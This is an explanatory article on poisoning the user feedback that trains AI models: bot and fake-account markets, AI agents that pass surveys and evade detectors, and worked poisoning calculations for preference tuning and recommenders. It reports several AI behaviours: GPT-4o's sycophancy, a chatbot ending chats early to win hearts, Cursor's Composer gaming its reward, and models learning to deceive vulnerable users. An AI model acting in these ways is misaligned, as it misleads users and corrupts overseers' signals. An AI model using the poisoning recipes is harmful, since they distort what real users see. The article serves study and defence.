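# Faking the human feedback that AI models learn from: bots, deepfake faces and poisoned ratings

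## How models learn from people's reactions

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep learning from the people who use them. Video services record which clips viewers finish, chatbot companies collect thumbs up and thumbs down, and makers of coding assistants log which suggested edits programmers keep. The company turns each reaction into a number and adjusts the model so that its later outputs earn higher numbers. This only works if a real person had the reaction and meant it. Bots (programs that pose as users), networks of fake accounts and, where a camera records the reactions, deepfake faces can all supply fake reactions, which train the model toward what the people faking them want.

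Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs up. Implicit feedback is a judgement the company infers from behaviour or a bodily reaction, such as a click, reading time or a smile. The feedback channel is the path from a user's reaction to the number used in training.

Companies want implicit feedback mainly because users rarely rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's own developers. The 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns of conversation and rated about 200 of them, or 0.6%. Nam and her co-authors attribute this to a lack of motivation, since rating an answer interrupts work. They then had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message. About 8% of turns carried a positive or negative signal, more than 13 times the share that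 developers rated, and most of those signals were complaints. The model's labels are rough, agreeing with those of two of the researchers in 75% of a hand-labelled sample.

Other signals are just as easy to collect. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that users tend to spend more time on the responses they like, as shown by mouse and gaze data. Some laboratories now derive rewards from gaze and facial expressions too. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sorted users' replies in ordinary chats into praise, rephrased requests, complaints, corrections and requests for clarification. In the longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback. Even genuine praise can teach a model the wrong behaviour. In one of the two public chat collections they studied, many of the prompts that led to praise were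 attempts at jailbreaking (persuading a model to break its safety rules), and the users were praising the model for complying.

### One turn of the loop

For example, the code editor Cursor, reportedly now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), has a Tab feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains it on more than 400 million requests a day. The model shows a suggestion (the output), the programmer accepts it or keeps typing (the reaction), and the editor logs which happened.

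Cursor then converts each reaction into a reward. In a simplified version of its scheme, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), so a model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when it estimates that *p* is above 25%. Training makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. Cursor then releases the adjusted model and collects reactions to its suggestions for the next round. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

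The arithmetic also gives a first idea of what a fake is worth. Under the simplified scheme, one false acceptance cancels three honest rejections.

Converting a written reaction into a score takes more judgement. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to read the user's reply and score the assistant's attempt at 100 (exactly right), 80 (acceptable), 20 (needs adjusting) or 0 (wrong), or mark it as unclear. A later version first checks whether the reply is a clear verdict, and discards sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for effort alone.

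### What training does with a rating

Chatbot developers often start from comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. To turn such choices into scores they commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and makes the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

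Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to estimate scores from votes. Suppose 100 honest users compare A and B, and 73 choose A. The best-fitting gap between their scores is about 1. If an attacker adds 20 false votes for B, A's share falls to 61% and the gap to 0.44. With 46 false votes, the two answers tie. A real reward model, meaning a model trained to predict how much people will like an output, learns from many prompts, so honest votes on similar answers would reduce the effect. The false votes would also change the scores of answers nobody attacked.

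In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, minimises this quantity over all the rated pairs:

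$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

For a prompt *x*, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer that won the comparison and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one that lost. π<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how strongly training keeps π<sub>θ</sub> close to π<sub>ref</sub>. DPO makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, relative to the starting model. The update is larger when the model's current ranking of the pair disagrees with the vote. This is sensible when votes are honest, but DPO cannot tell a correction from a lie, so a false vote that contradicts the model also produces a large update.

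Comparisons are scarce in a live product. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, most feedback in practice is a lone thumbs up or down on a single response. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, built a method for exactly such labels:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y - \lambda_y\,\sigma\!\left(\pm\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - z_0\right]\right)$$

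The sign is plus for a thumbs up and minus for a thumbs down, and λ<sub>y</sub> sets how much each kind of rating counts. The baseline, *z*<sub>0</sub>, is an estimate of how far the model as a whole has moved from its starting point. KTO makes a liked answer more likely relative to that baseline and a disliked one less likely. It matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and in one test it still beat DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the positive examples.

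In KTO, a rating's influence fades towards zero when it strongly contradicts what the model has already learned, which Ethayarajh and his co-authors consider partial protection against mislabelled data. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when users disagree about the same prompt, KTO shifts the model towards the majority's answer, whereas DPO can in the worst case favour the minority's. That should help against a few dishonest voters on a popular question, but not on a question that only dishonest voters have rated.

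If thumbs down outnumber thumbs up by ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise counting each thumbs up 10 to 15 times. A fake rating of the rarer kind gets the same extra weight.

### Three deployed systems, and what went wrong without an attacker

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts, a pattern known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company rates each training response on several signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it, and that the weights between these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, combined with other changes,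 weakened the primary reward that had been limiting sycophancy. The report doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the ratings probably played a part but aren't proven to be the only cause.

OpenAI's checks before release failed to stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had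 used users' approval both as a training reward and as evidence that the training had worked, which made that approval a poor check on the training.

Meta measured the same kind of pressure in a controlled way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can put on a message. A heart is a deliberate judgement, so it belongs with explicit feedback, although the paper calls it an implicit signal. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The team chose hearts because they correlated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot,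 the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users actually gave hearts.

They then trained three chatbots with the same weights for helpfulness and safety, changing only the weight on this "love" score (0, 0.1 or 0.3). They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users. The results are below, alongside the offline test scores.

| Weight on love | Change in heart rate | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score | Safety violations |
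|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | about −4% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | about −16% | 12.7% |

The chatbot learned to say goodbye because people tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. After training, the chatbot began to end conversations early, in some cases saying goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta's reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so it would not reliably penalize a false statement made in a cheerful tone.

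Cursor can use data from real sessions to update Composer, its model for longer coding tasks, in about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which a course by Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) from these sessions, turns them into rewards, updates the model, runs it through test suites to catch regressions, and deploys it. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

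During training, Composer learned to exploit two loopholes in its reward. Cursor had been discarding every example in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). These calls were therefore never penalized, and Composer learned to make them on tasks it would probably have failed. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of edits was falling and changed the reward function.

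Jackson and his co-authors argue that real users also make such tricks harder to sustain, because people with work to do will not put up with them, and that each attempted trick then serves as a bug report. They say this works only if the reward captures what users want. Their argument also requires the users to be real. Five hours is a short time to notice that some users are fake, and a test suite for coding ability would not necessarily reveal a narrow change, such as a new preference for one company's software library.

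### Reward hacking and poisoning

The goodbyes and the broken tool calls are examples of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. Reward hacking does not require human feedback. Cursor saw it again in Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks, where software tests supplied the reward. GPT-4o's sycophancy is closely related, since honest users did reward the agreeable answers.

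Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, covers failures caused by an adversary and excludes those caused by design flaws. Engineers address reward hacking, which comes from a design flaw, by repairing the reward. Even a flawless reward doesn't help against poisoning, because the training works as designed but on false reactions, so the defender has to find out where the reactions came from.

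A chatbot that ends every chat with an expression of love might have learned to do so from sincere heart reactions or from bought ones, and it may not be possible to tell which from its behaviour alone. A reward that only loosely tracks the quality of a reply also makes an attack easier, because the attacker can get more hearts for a message by copying the style that already attracts them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive, although no attacker was involved. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. Real users may differ from simulated ones, but the experiment suggests that an unusual minority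 of raters can change a model's behaviour in a narrow set of cases that average scores do not reveal. Someone poisoning the feedback would want to target such cases.

### What the attacker controls

A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker here is an outsider with the rights of an ordinary user, but with as many accounts as they can create or buy. They control their own behaviour, including what they type, click and rate. They also control their devices, including the software and the picture the camera delivers. They do not control the training code, the reward formula or other people's reactions, and they cannot write the model's outputs. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) defines this formally. Each training record consists of a prompt, a response and a rating. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the response always comes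 from the model.

Hillel and colleagues found in experiments that a single user's ratings could plant false facts in a model. According to them, developers had three reasons to think feedback from dishonest users carried little risk. Many honest users would dilute a few bad ones. Preference tuning, which covers methods such as DPO and KTO that train on ratings, seemed to change a model's tone but not its knowledge. And users could only rate what the model had written, although they can steer what it writes with a prompt.

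Theoretical work often assumes an attacker with more control over the data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) examines how many samples an attacker needs to force a chosen behaviour when they can write new preference data, either as a complete dataset or as an addition to an existing one. Such an attacker is more like a dishonest data supplier than a dishonest user, and results for one do not necessarily apply to the other.

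The attacker may want to promote a product, a video or a political message, suppress a rival's, or plant a claim for the model to repeat. Vassilev and his co-authors would class all of these as targeted poisoning. Availability poisoning, in their terms, is meant to degrade the whole model. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker has chosen. It is the hardest to notice because the model otherwise behaves normally. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which small amounts of poisoned preference data made models less helpful and less truthful, or planted backdoors that bypassed their safety training. Larger models were not inherently more resistant.

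How much the attacker knows matters too. Few outsiders know a company's exact reward, but published accounts like Cursor's and Meta's reveal a good deal about it. Any safeguard should therefore be tested against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

A fake can enter the feedback channel at several points:

- **The reaction.** A bot clicks, a paid worker praises, or someone holds a mask or a screen up to a camera. The equipment works correctly and records a false event.
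- **The device.** Cursor's pipeline begins with software on the user's own machine that translates actions into signals. Whoever owns the machine could alter that software to report events that never happened, or feed false video to a program that expects a camera.
- **The account.** One party poses as thousands of people, which defeats any rule that merely limits how much each user counts.
- **The conversion.** Where a language model scores the wording of a reply, the attacker can choose words to suit the scorer.
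- **The selection of training data.** Meta raised the share of hearted messages from about 0.1% in live traffic to 10% in the training set. A message with a fake heart was therefore roughly a hundred times as likely to end up there as a message without one. The team also left adversarial examples in, after a light filter had made little difference, and relied on the separate safety reward to offset them.
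- **The release test.** At Meta's baseline rate a million prompts bring in about 1,000 hearts, so the 9.7% gain of the middle version amounts to fewer than 100 extra hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, so fake hearts scattered without regard to content would fall on all three alike and mostly cancel out. Hearts given only to answers with a certain trait would favour whichever version shows that trait most.

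## Faking clicks, likes and watch time with bots

Companies usually tie each reaction to an account, so anyone who wants to fake reactions in bulk first needs many accounts. Most large platforms try to limit bulk registration by texting a one-time code to a phone number when someone signs up. Sellers get around this check by holding large stocks of phone numbers and passing on the codes for a fee. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), by Dek, Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, studies this market using an index that tracks the daily price of one verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

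Verifying a fake account is usually cheap. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. It was higher in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24), where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. The worldwide average was about $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok, but $1.02 for WhatsApp.

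Cheap verifications often fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to register American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large supplier and more than 90% with another. At 26 cents an attempt, with no refunds for failures, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first supplier and $0.29 from the second. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of phone number. Virtual numbers cost little, but many platforms have learned to recognise and block them, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's. Physical SIM cards also need large banks of phones to hold them, which limits supply more than the price of a single code does. But one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, so sellers can spread that cost.

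### Scripts, phones, people and stolen accounts

The cheapest way to use the accounts is with a script, a program that logs in to one after another and repeats a fixed action. A script can easily produce a view or a like, which can look the same in a company's log as a real one, but it is bad at anything that has to fit the context, such as a comment. An earlier study that Dek co-authored found that about ten euros bought some 90,000 fake views of a typical post, or only 200 fake comments. Scripts are also repetitive, and a platform that notices many registrations or likes from one internet address can block that address.

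Banks of phones use real handsets, SIM cards and mobile connections, so checks on the device or the network find little wrong. However, the operator has to buy and maintain the hardware, and each phone can produce only a limited amount of fake activity. This limit matters most for watch time. A phone that plays one 30-second clip at a time can finish at most 2,880 clips a day, but it could give that many likes much faster. An operator who can alter the app to report viewing that never took place avoids this limit.

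Paid workers move a mouse, hesitate and make typing errors like anyone else, and only their motive is false. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a global industry of people who fill in surveys for money and swap advice on how to get into them. Many respondents who looked like bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English. Wages and working hours limit how much feedback paid workers can fake, and quality drops when they don't understand what they are rating.

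A hijacked account comes with a real person's history and contacts, so filters that distrust new accounts will tend to trust it. Neither the Cambridge team nor the NATO-accredited researchers described below priced hijacked accounts separately. The supply depends on how many users have weak protection, and the owner may notice and take the account back. The experts interviewed for Ofcom's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, whose views are not those of the British regulator, think that account verification and multi-factor login can dramatically reduce such break-ins, at some inconvenience to honest users.

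### What a few hundred euros bought in 2025

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence (StratCom), a research body in Riga, has bought fake engagement in six rounds since 2019 to see how much of it social networks remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) covers the latest round, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 non-political posts. They then ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers.

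The orders brought in 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and the researchers identified 30,011 accounts that had delivered them. In their summary, the researchers report a total of more than 100,000 engagements. These four types add up to 99,045, and followers, which the researchers did not list separately, may account for the rest.

The main purchases probably cost between €200 and €250. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give €252 as the cost of these purchases, but they give the same figure for a separate advertising test, whose two parts came to €130 and €121. Latvian financial investigators traced the payments and put the experiment's ten cryptocurrency transfers at about $230 in total, or roughly €200. At €250, each fake reaction would have cost about a quarter of a cent.

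An average account supplied only three or four of the reactions, too few for a per-user limit to catch.

The researchers checked the fake engagement for four weeks and the accounts behind it after five.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still online, 2025 | Fake engagement still online, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% | 99% |
| X | 82% | 43% | 62% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% | 79% |
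| Bluesky | 55% | 100% | not tested |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% | 93% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% | over 99% |

The two values for TikTok come from the same publication, which gives 68.13% in a table and 83.13% in the text. One is presumably a typo.

Deleting a fake account did not always delete its engagement. VKontakte, a Russian social network, deleted nearly all the fake accounts but left 70% of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half of the accounts but none of the engagement. A developer who trains on stored reactions would have to delete those left by fake accounts separately.

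A platform could do well in one test and badly in another. In the advertising test, the researchers bought fake comments for paid posts on five platforms. After three days Instagram had let through 340% of the number ordered, X 25%, YouTube 21%, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. Yet TikTok removed the smallest share of fake accounts in the main experiment. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake engagement only from those posts. Five days after the researchers reported the accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them, and X had removed 2.5%.

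Earlier rounds were smaller. In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) report that €58 bought about 24,000 reactions to 44 posts in 2024, close to the same unit price, and that 86% of the reactions were still online after four weeks. They suspected that most platforms had missed the purchases because there were so few, and warned that an attacker could escape notice by splitting a large campaign into small ones.

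Removal has improved since then. On average, the platforms deleted 50.4% of the fake accounts in 2025, up from 15% in 2024 according to the 2024 publication, or 13% according to the later one. The 2025 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers waited a week longer before checking. VKontakte's rate also rose from 2% to 96%, and without it the 2025 average would be about 43%. Sellers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within three days in 2025, down from 96% the year before, which Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues take as a sign of better detection.

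These figures cover only engagement that was still publicly visible, and they do not prove that any ranking model learned from the fake engagement. A platform can leave a fake like on display while excluding it from its recommendations and training data. Doing so quietly keeps sellers from learning which of their accounts still work. However, most of the engagement arrived within three days, so a model that trains on new reactions every few hours could have learned from a fake like weeks before anyone deleted it. StratCom measured neither recommendations nor watch time. A purchased view adds one to a public counter, but it may not have lasted long enough to count as interest.

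### Digg

Digg, a site where users vote links and posts up, found that its votes had become unreliable. Its founder, Kevin Rose, relaunched it as an open beta in January 2026, and it closed two months later, the Daily Dot reported. According to the company's statement, quoted by 9to5Mac, spammers noticed almost at once that links from Digg still carried significant weight in Google's search results, and automated accounts and AI agents arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but this wasn't enough. The company said that trustworthy votes and comments are the foundation of a community platform.

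Digg also said it closed because it couldn't find enough demand for its product against established competitors, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). The two problems may have made each other worse, since a site with few genuine voters needs fewer fake ones to swing a result. But a company laying off staff has an interest in blaming something outside its control, and the number of banned accounts doesn't show how many fakes remained or how far they changed what people saw. The case is good evidence that a company with commercial bot filters can lose confidence in its votes, but weaker evidence that bots caused the site to close.

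The spammers wanted votes on Digg because those votes affected another company's search engine. Someone can fake feedback without caring about, or even knowing of, the model that later trains on it.

### AI agents and human-looking behaviour

An AI agent here is a program that uses a language model to read a web page and decide what to click or type. Unlike a script, it can, for example, leave a comment that fits the post above it. Cyabra, a company that contributed an analysis to the StratCom publication, found that newer fake accounts place short, relevant comments under posts that real people are already reading, while older ones mostly boosted one another. It examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 and classed 22% as fake. Cyabra's system is proprietary, so that share is hard to check.

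Websites can also record how a visitor moves the mouse, types and scrolls. Most agents are poor at imitating how people do this. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. Some agents pasted whole passages or filled in fields directly, and those that typed left only a few milliseconds between keystrokes. The agents also scrolled in sudden jumps. A classifier trained on such records distinguished the agents from the students almost without error, whereas Cloudflare's commercial bot filter caught one of the seven agents. These agents were not built to pass as human.

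Filters trained only to separate humans from bots can mistake AI agents for humans. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors and tested them on 1,025 sessions in which an AI model operated a browser. Three of the four classified between 30% and 39% of the sessions as human. After the researchers added "agent" as a third category, the detectors they retrained missed no agent sessions, even when the agent replayed cursor movements recorded from real people. The automation software reproduced the cursor's path but not all the signals that a physical mouse produces.

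That result probably overstates how easy detection is. Choudhary and colleagues recorded people solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to block bots), while the agent filled in forms and read articles, so the detectors may partly have learned to tell the tasks apart. An adaptive attacker can also change the agent's software as well as its movements. In November 2026, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues reported in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that publicly released detectors classified their synthetic mouse and typing traces as human, although the timing between actions still gave defenders a usable clue.

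Bots that imitate human mouse movements can mislead developers who hope to infer preferences from those movements. The attacker chooses which answer the simulated user lingers on, so a trace that passes as human can still indicate a false preference.

### AI agents that answer surveys

Online surveys are the closest well-studied parallel to chatbot ratings. Strangers give their opinions through a web page, often for a small payment, and someone treats the totals as what people think. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent to test whether the usual safeguards still work. For each survey, the program received an invented person's age, education, income, state and party, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

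The bot passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. It declined 97.7% of the time when given tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. Completing a survey cost about five cents and might pay $1.50.

Westwood also told the program never to answer in a way that was negative toward China. It then named China as America's main military rival in 11.7% of trials, compared with 86.3% without the instruction. When told to favour a political party, the invented people still reported their own party affiliation accurately. An attacker poisoning a model's feedback would want much the same kind of respondent, one who seems ordinary except on the question the attacker wants to influence. Westwood calculated that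 between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed who was leading in each of seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 participants, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. At his prices the answers would have cost less than $3 per poll, though the attacker would also have needed that many accounts in the polling company's panel.

The 99.8% covers only the answers. Westwood's program could also simulate reading times, mouse movements and typing, but he switched that part off for most of the data to save time. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader objection that passing one survey is much easier than remaining in a managed panel, where the company tracks each participant's devices and behaviour over many surveys. One of its five authors works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise the company. The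 objection is still sound, and it also applies to rating systems that keep a history of each user.

Researchers disagree about how many survey respondents are already AI agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint, funded by Prolific, in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detector. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more reliable than average.

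*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used tests meant to tell humans from AI agents. The researchers first gave 12 tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail them, and found only five useful. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Some of those who failed were probably humans who had pasted text or looked up answers, so these shares are not a count of agents.

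Typing was the best single test. It flagged every commercial agent that worked without human help, including those using an extended version of Westwood's instructions, and none of the people tested in person. Six agents built by independent experts who hadn't seen the survey also failed. A seventh was never caught, but its designer knew the tests, could practise on them and left one of the five out of the attempt. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, about 125 times Westwood's estimate.

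*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that opened in September 2025 and was expected to get about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had written most of them. Such a large jump was hard to miss, but 20 extra responses might have gone unnoticed.

Zhang and colleagues are reassured by the cost of the agent they could not detect, since nobody makes money by spending $6.23 to earn a $1 survey fee. That reasoning holds for people who fake surveys for the fee. But someone who wants a chatbot to recommend a product makes money from the product's sales, and 100 undetected ratings at the same price would cost $623. Whether that deters them depends on how many ratings it takes to change the model.

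## How fake engagement changes what a recommender shows

A recommender is a model that chooses which products, videos or posts each user sees. Most recommenders predict a person's tastes partly from other people's behaviour, which is called collaborative filtering. A fake account can therefore change what real users see without contacting them.

The training data is a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In the usual form, described in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a 1 means that the user viewed, bought or liked the item, and a 0 means only that the company has no record of the user doing so. The user may dislike an item marked 0 or may never have come across it. The recommender predicts a score for each item marked 0 and shows each user the ones with the highest scores.

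### How a fake row reaches a real user

One common method, matrix factorisation, gives every user *u* and every item *i* a short list of numbers, called a vector. The predicted score is the product of the two vectors:

$$\hat r_{ui} = \mathbf u_u^{\top}\mathbf v_i$$

Training adjusts the vectors until the scores are high where the table has a 1 and low elsewhere. Items that attract the same users end up with similar vectors.

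Suppose an attacker adds fake rows in which each account has watched a popular film and an obscure one, the target. Training moves the two films' vectors closer together so that both get a high score in those rows. The recommender uses the same film vectors for everyone, so the target's score also rises for real users who like the popular film. If a fan's vector is (1, 0) and the target's is (0.1, 0.9), the fan's score for the target is 0.1. If the fake rows move the target's vector to (0.4, 0.8), that score rises to 0.4 without any new activity from the fan.

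The effect is easier to see in a "related products" list based on simple counting. Suppose 2,000 people have viewed a popular camera in a shop. Under the camera, the shop lists the three other products that had the most viewers among those people. An attacker wants a little-known battery on that list and has 50 fake accounts view both the camera and the battery.

| Product | Viewers shared with the camera, before | After 50 fake accounts | On the list? |
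|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 120 | 120 | stays |
| Case | 80 | 80 | stays |
| Tripod | 45 | 45 | drops off |
| Strap | 40 | 40 | never on it |
| Battery (target) | 5 | 55 | enters in third place |

Everyone who opens the camera's page now sees the battery, though only five real people had looked at both. The attacker needed only 41 of the 50 accounts to move the battery ahead of the tripod. If the shop has 100,000 users, all 50 accounts make up 0.05% of them.

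Raw counts favour bestsellers, so a shop may divide each count of shared viewers by the square root of the two products' total viewers multiplied together. If 400 people have viewed the tripod, it scores 45/√(2,000 × 400), or 0.050. If 20 people have viewed the battery, it starts at 5/√(2,000 × 20), or 0.025. Seven fake accounts raise the battery's score to 12/√(2,007 × 27), or 0.052, overtaking the tripod. The correction, meant to help lesser-known products, reduces the number of fake accounts needed from 41 to seven. The shop could respond by listing only products with at least 30 shared viewers, which would raise the number needed to 25 but would also exclude some legitimate new products.

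### Choosing the fake profiles

Researchers call this kind of poisoning a shilling or injective attack. The plainer name is a fake-profile attack, since the attacker adds accounts with invented histories. Against models that learn vectors, simply pairing two items has little effect. When Xie and colleagues tried an attack of this kind on a set of film ratings, the share of users who saw at least one of five target films in their top 20 rose only from 6.1% to 6.4%. Stronger attacks treat the choice of profiles as an optimisation problem with two levels:

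$$\min_{R^f}\; L_{\text{atk}}\big(\hat R^r(\theta^*)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{rec}}\big(R^r, R^f;\theta\big)$$

Here *R<sup>r</sup>* is the real users' part of the table, *R<sup>f</sup>* is the fake part, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The right-hand side is the company's ordinary training, which finds the parameters θ* that best fit all the rows, real and fake. The left-hand side is the attacker's problem. They look for the fake rows that, after the company has trained on them, give real users the scores the attacker wants. To promote a target *t* to everyone, the attacker can use this loss:

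$$L_{\text{atk}} = -\sum_{u}\log\frac{e^{\hat r_{ut}}}{\sum_{i} e^{\hat r_{ui}}}$$

The sum over *u* covers only real users. The loss falls as the target's score rises relative to all other items' scores. Limits on how many accounts the attacker can add and how many items each account can interact with keep the problem realistic.

Attackers cannot test every possible set of fake profiles. With 60 fake accounts, 38 items per account and a catalogue of 3,232 films, the number of combinations has about 8,000 digits. Instead, they can train a stand-in model on whatever data they can get, calculate how a small change to each fake profile would affect the target's scores, adjust the profiles and repeat. They hope the profiles will also work on the company's real model, which they cannot see.

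### How few accounts are enough?

The poisoning rate in these studies is the number of fake accounts as a share of the users in the data. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks typically needed a rate of at least 1%, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. The paper's own attack needs fewer because it promotes the target through a second item, the trigger, which the intended audience is more easily persuaded to like. The fake profiles make the trigger more attractive to that audience and pair it with the target, as the fake accounts in the shop paired the battery with the camera. The attack's loss function gives equal weight to promoting the trigger and the target.

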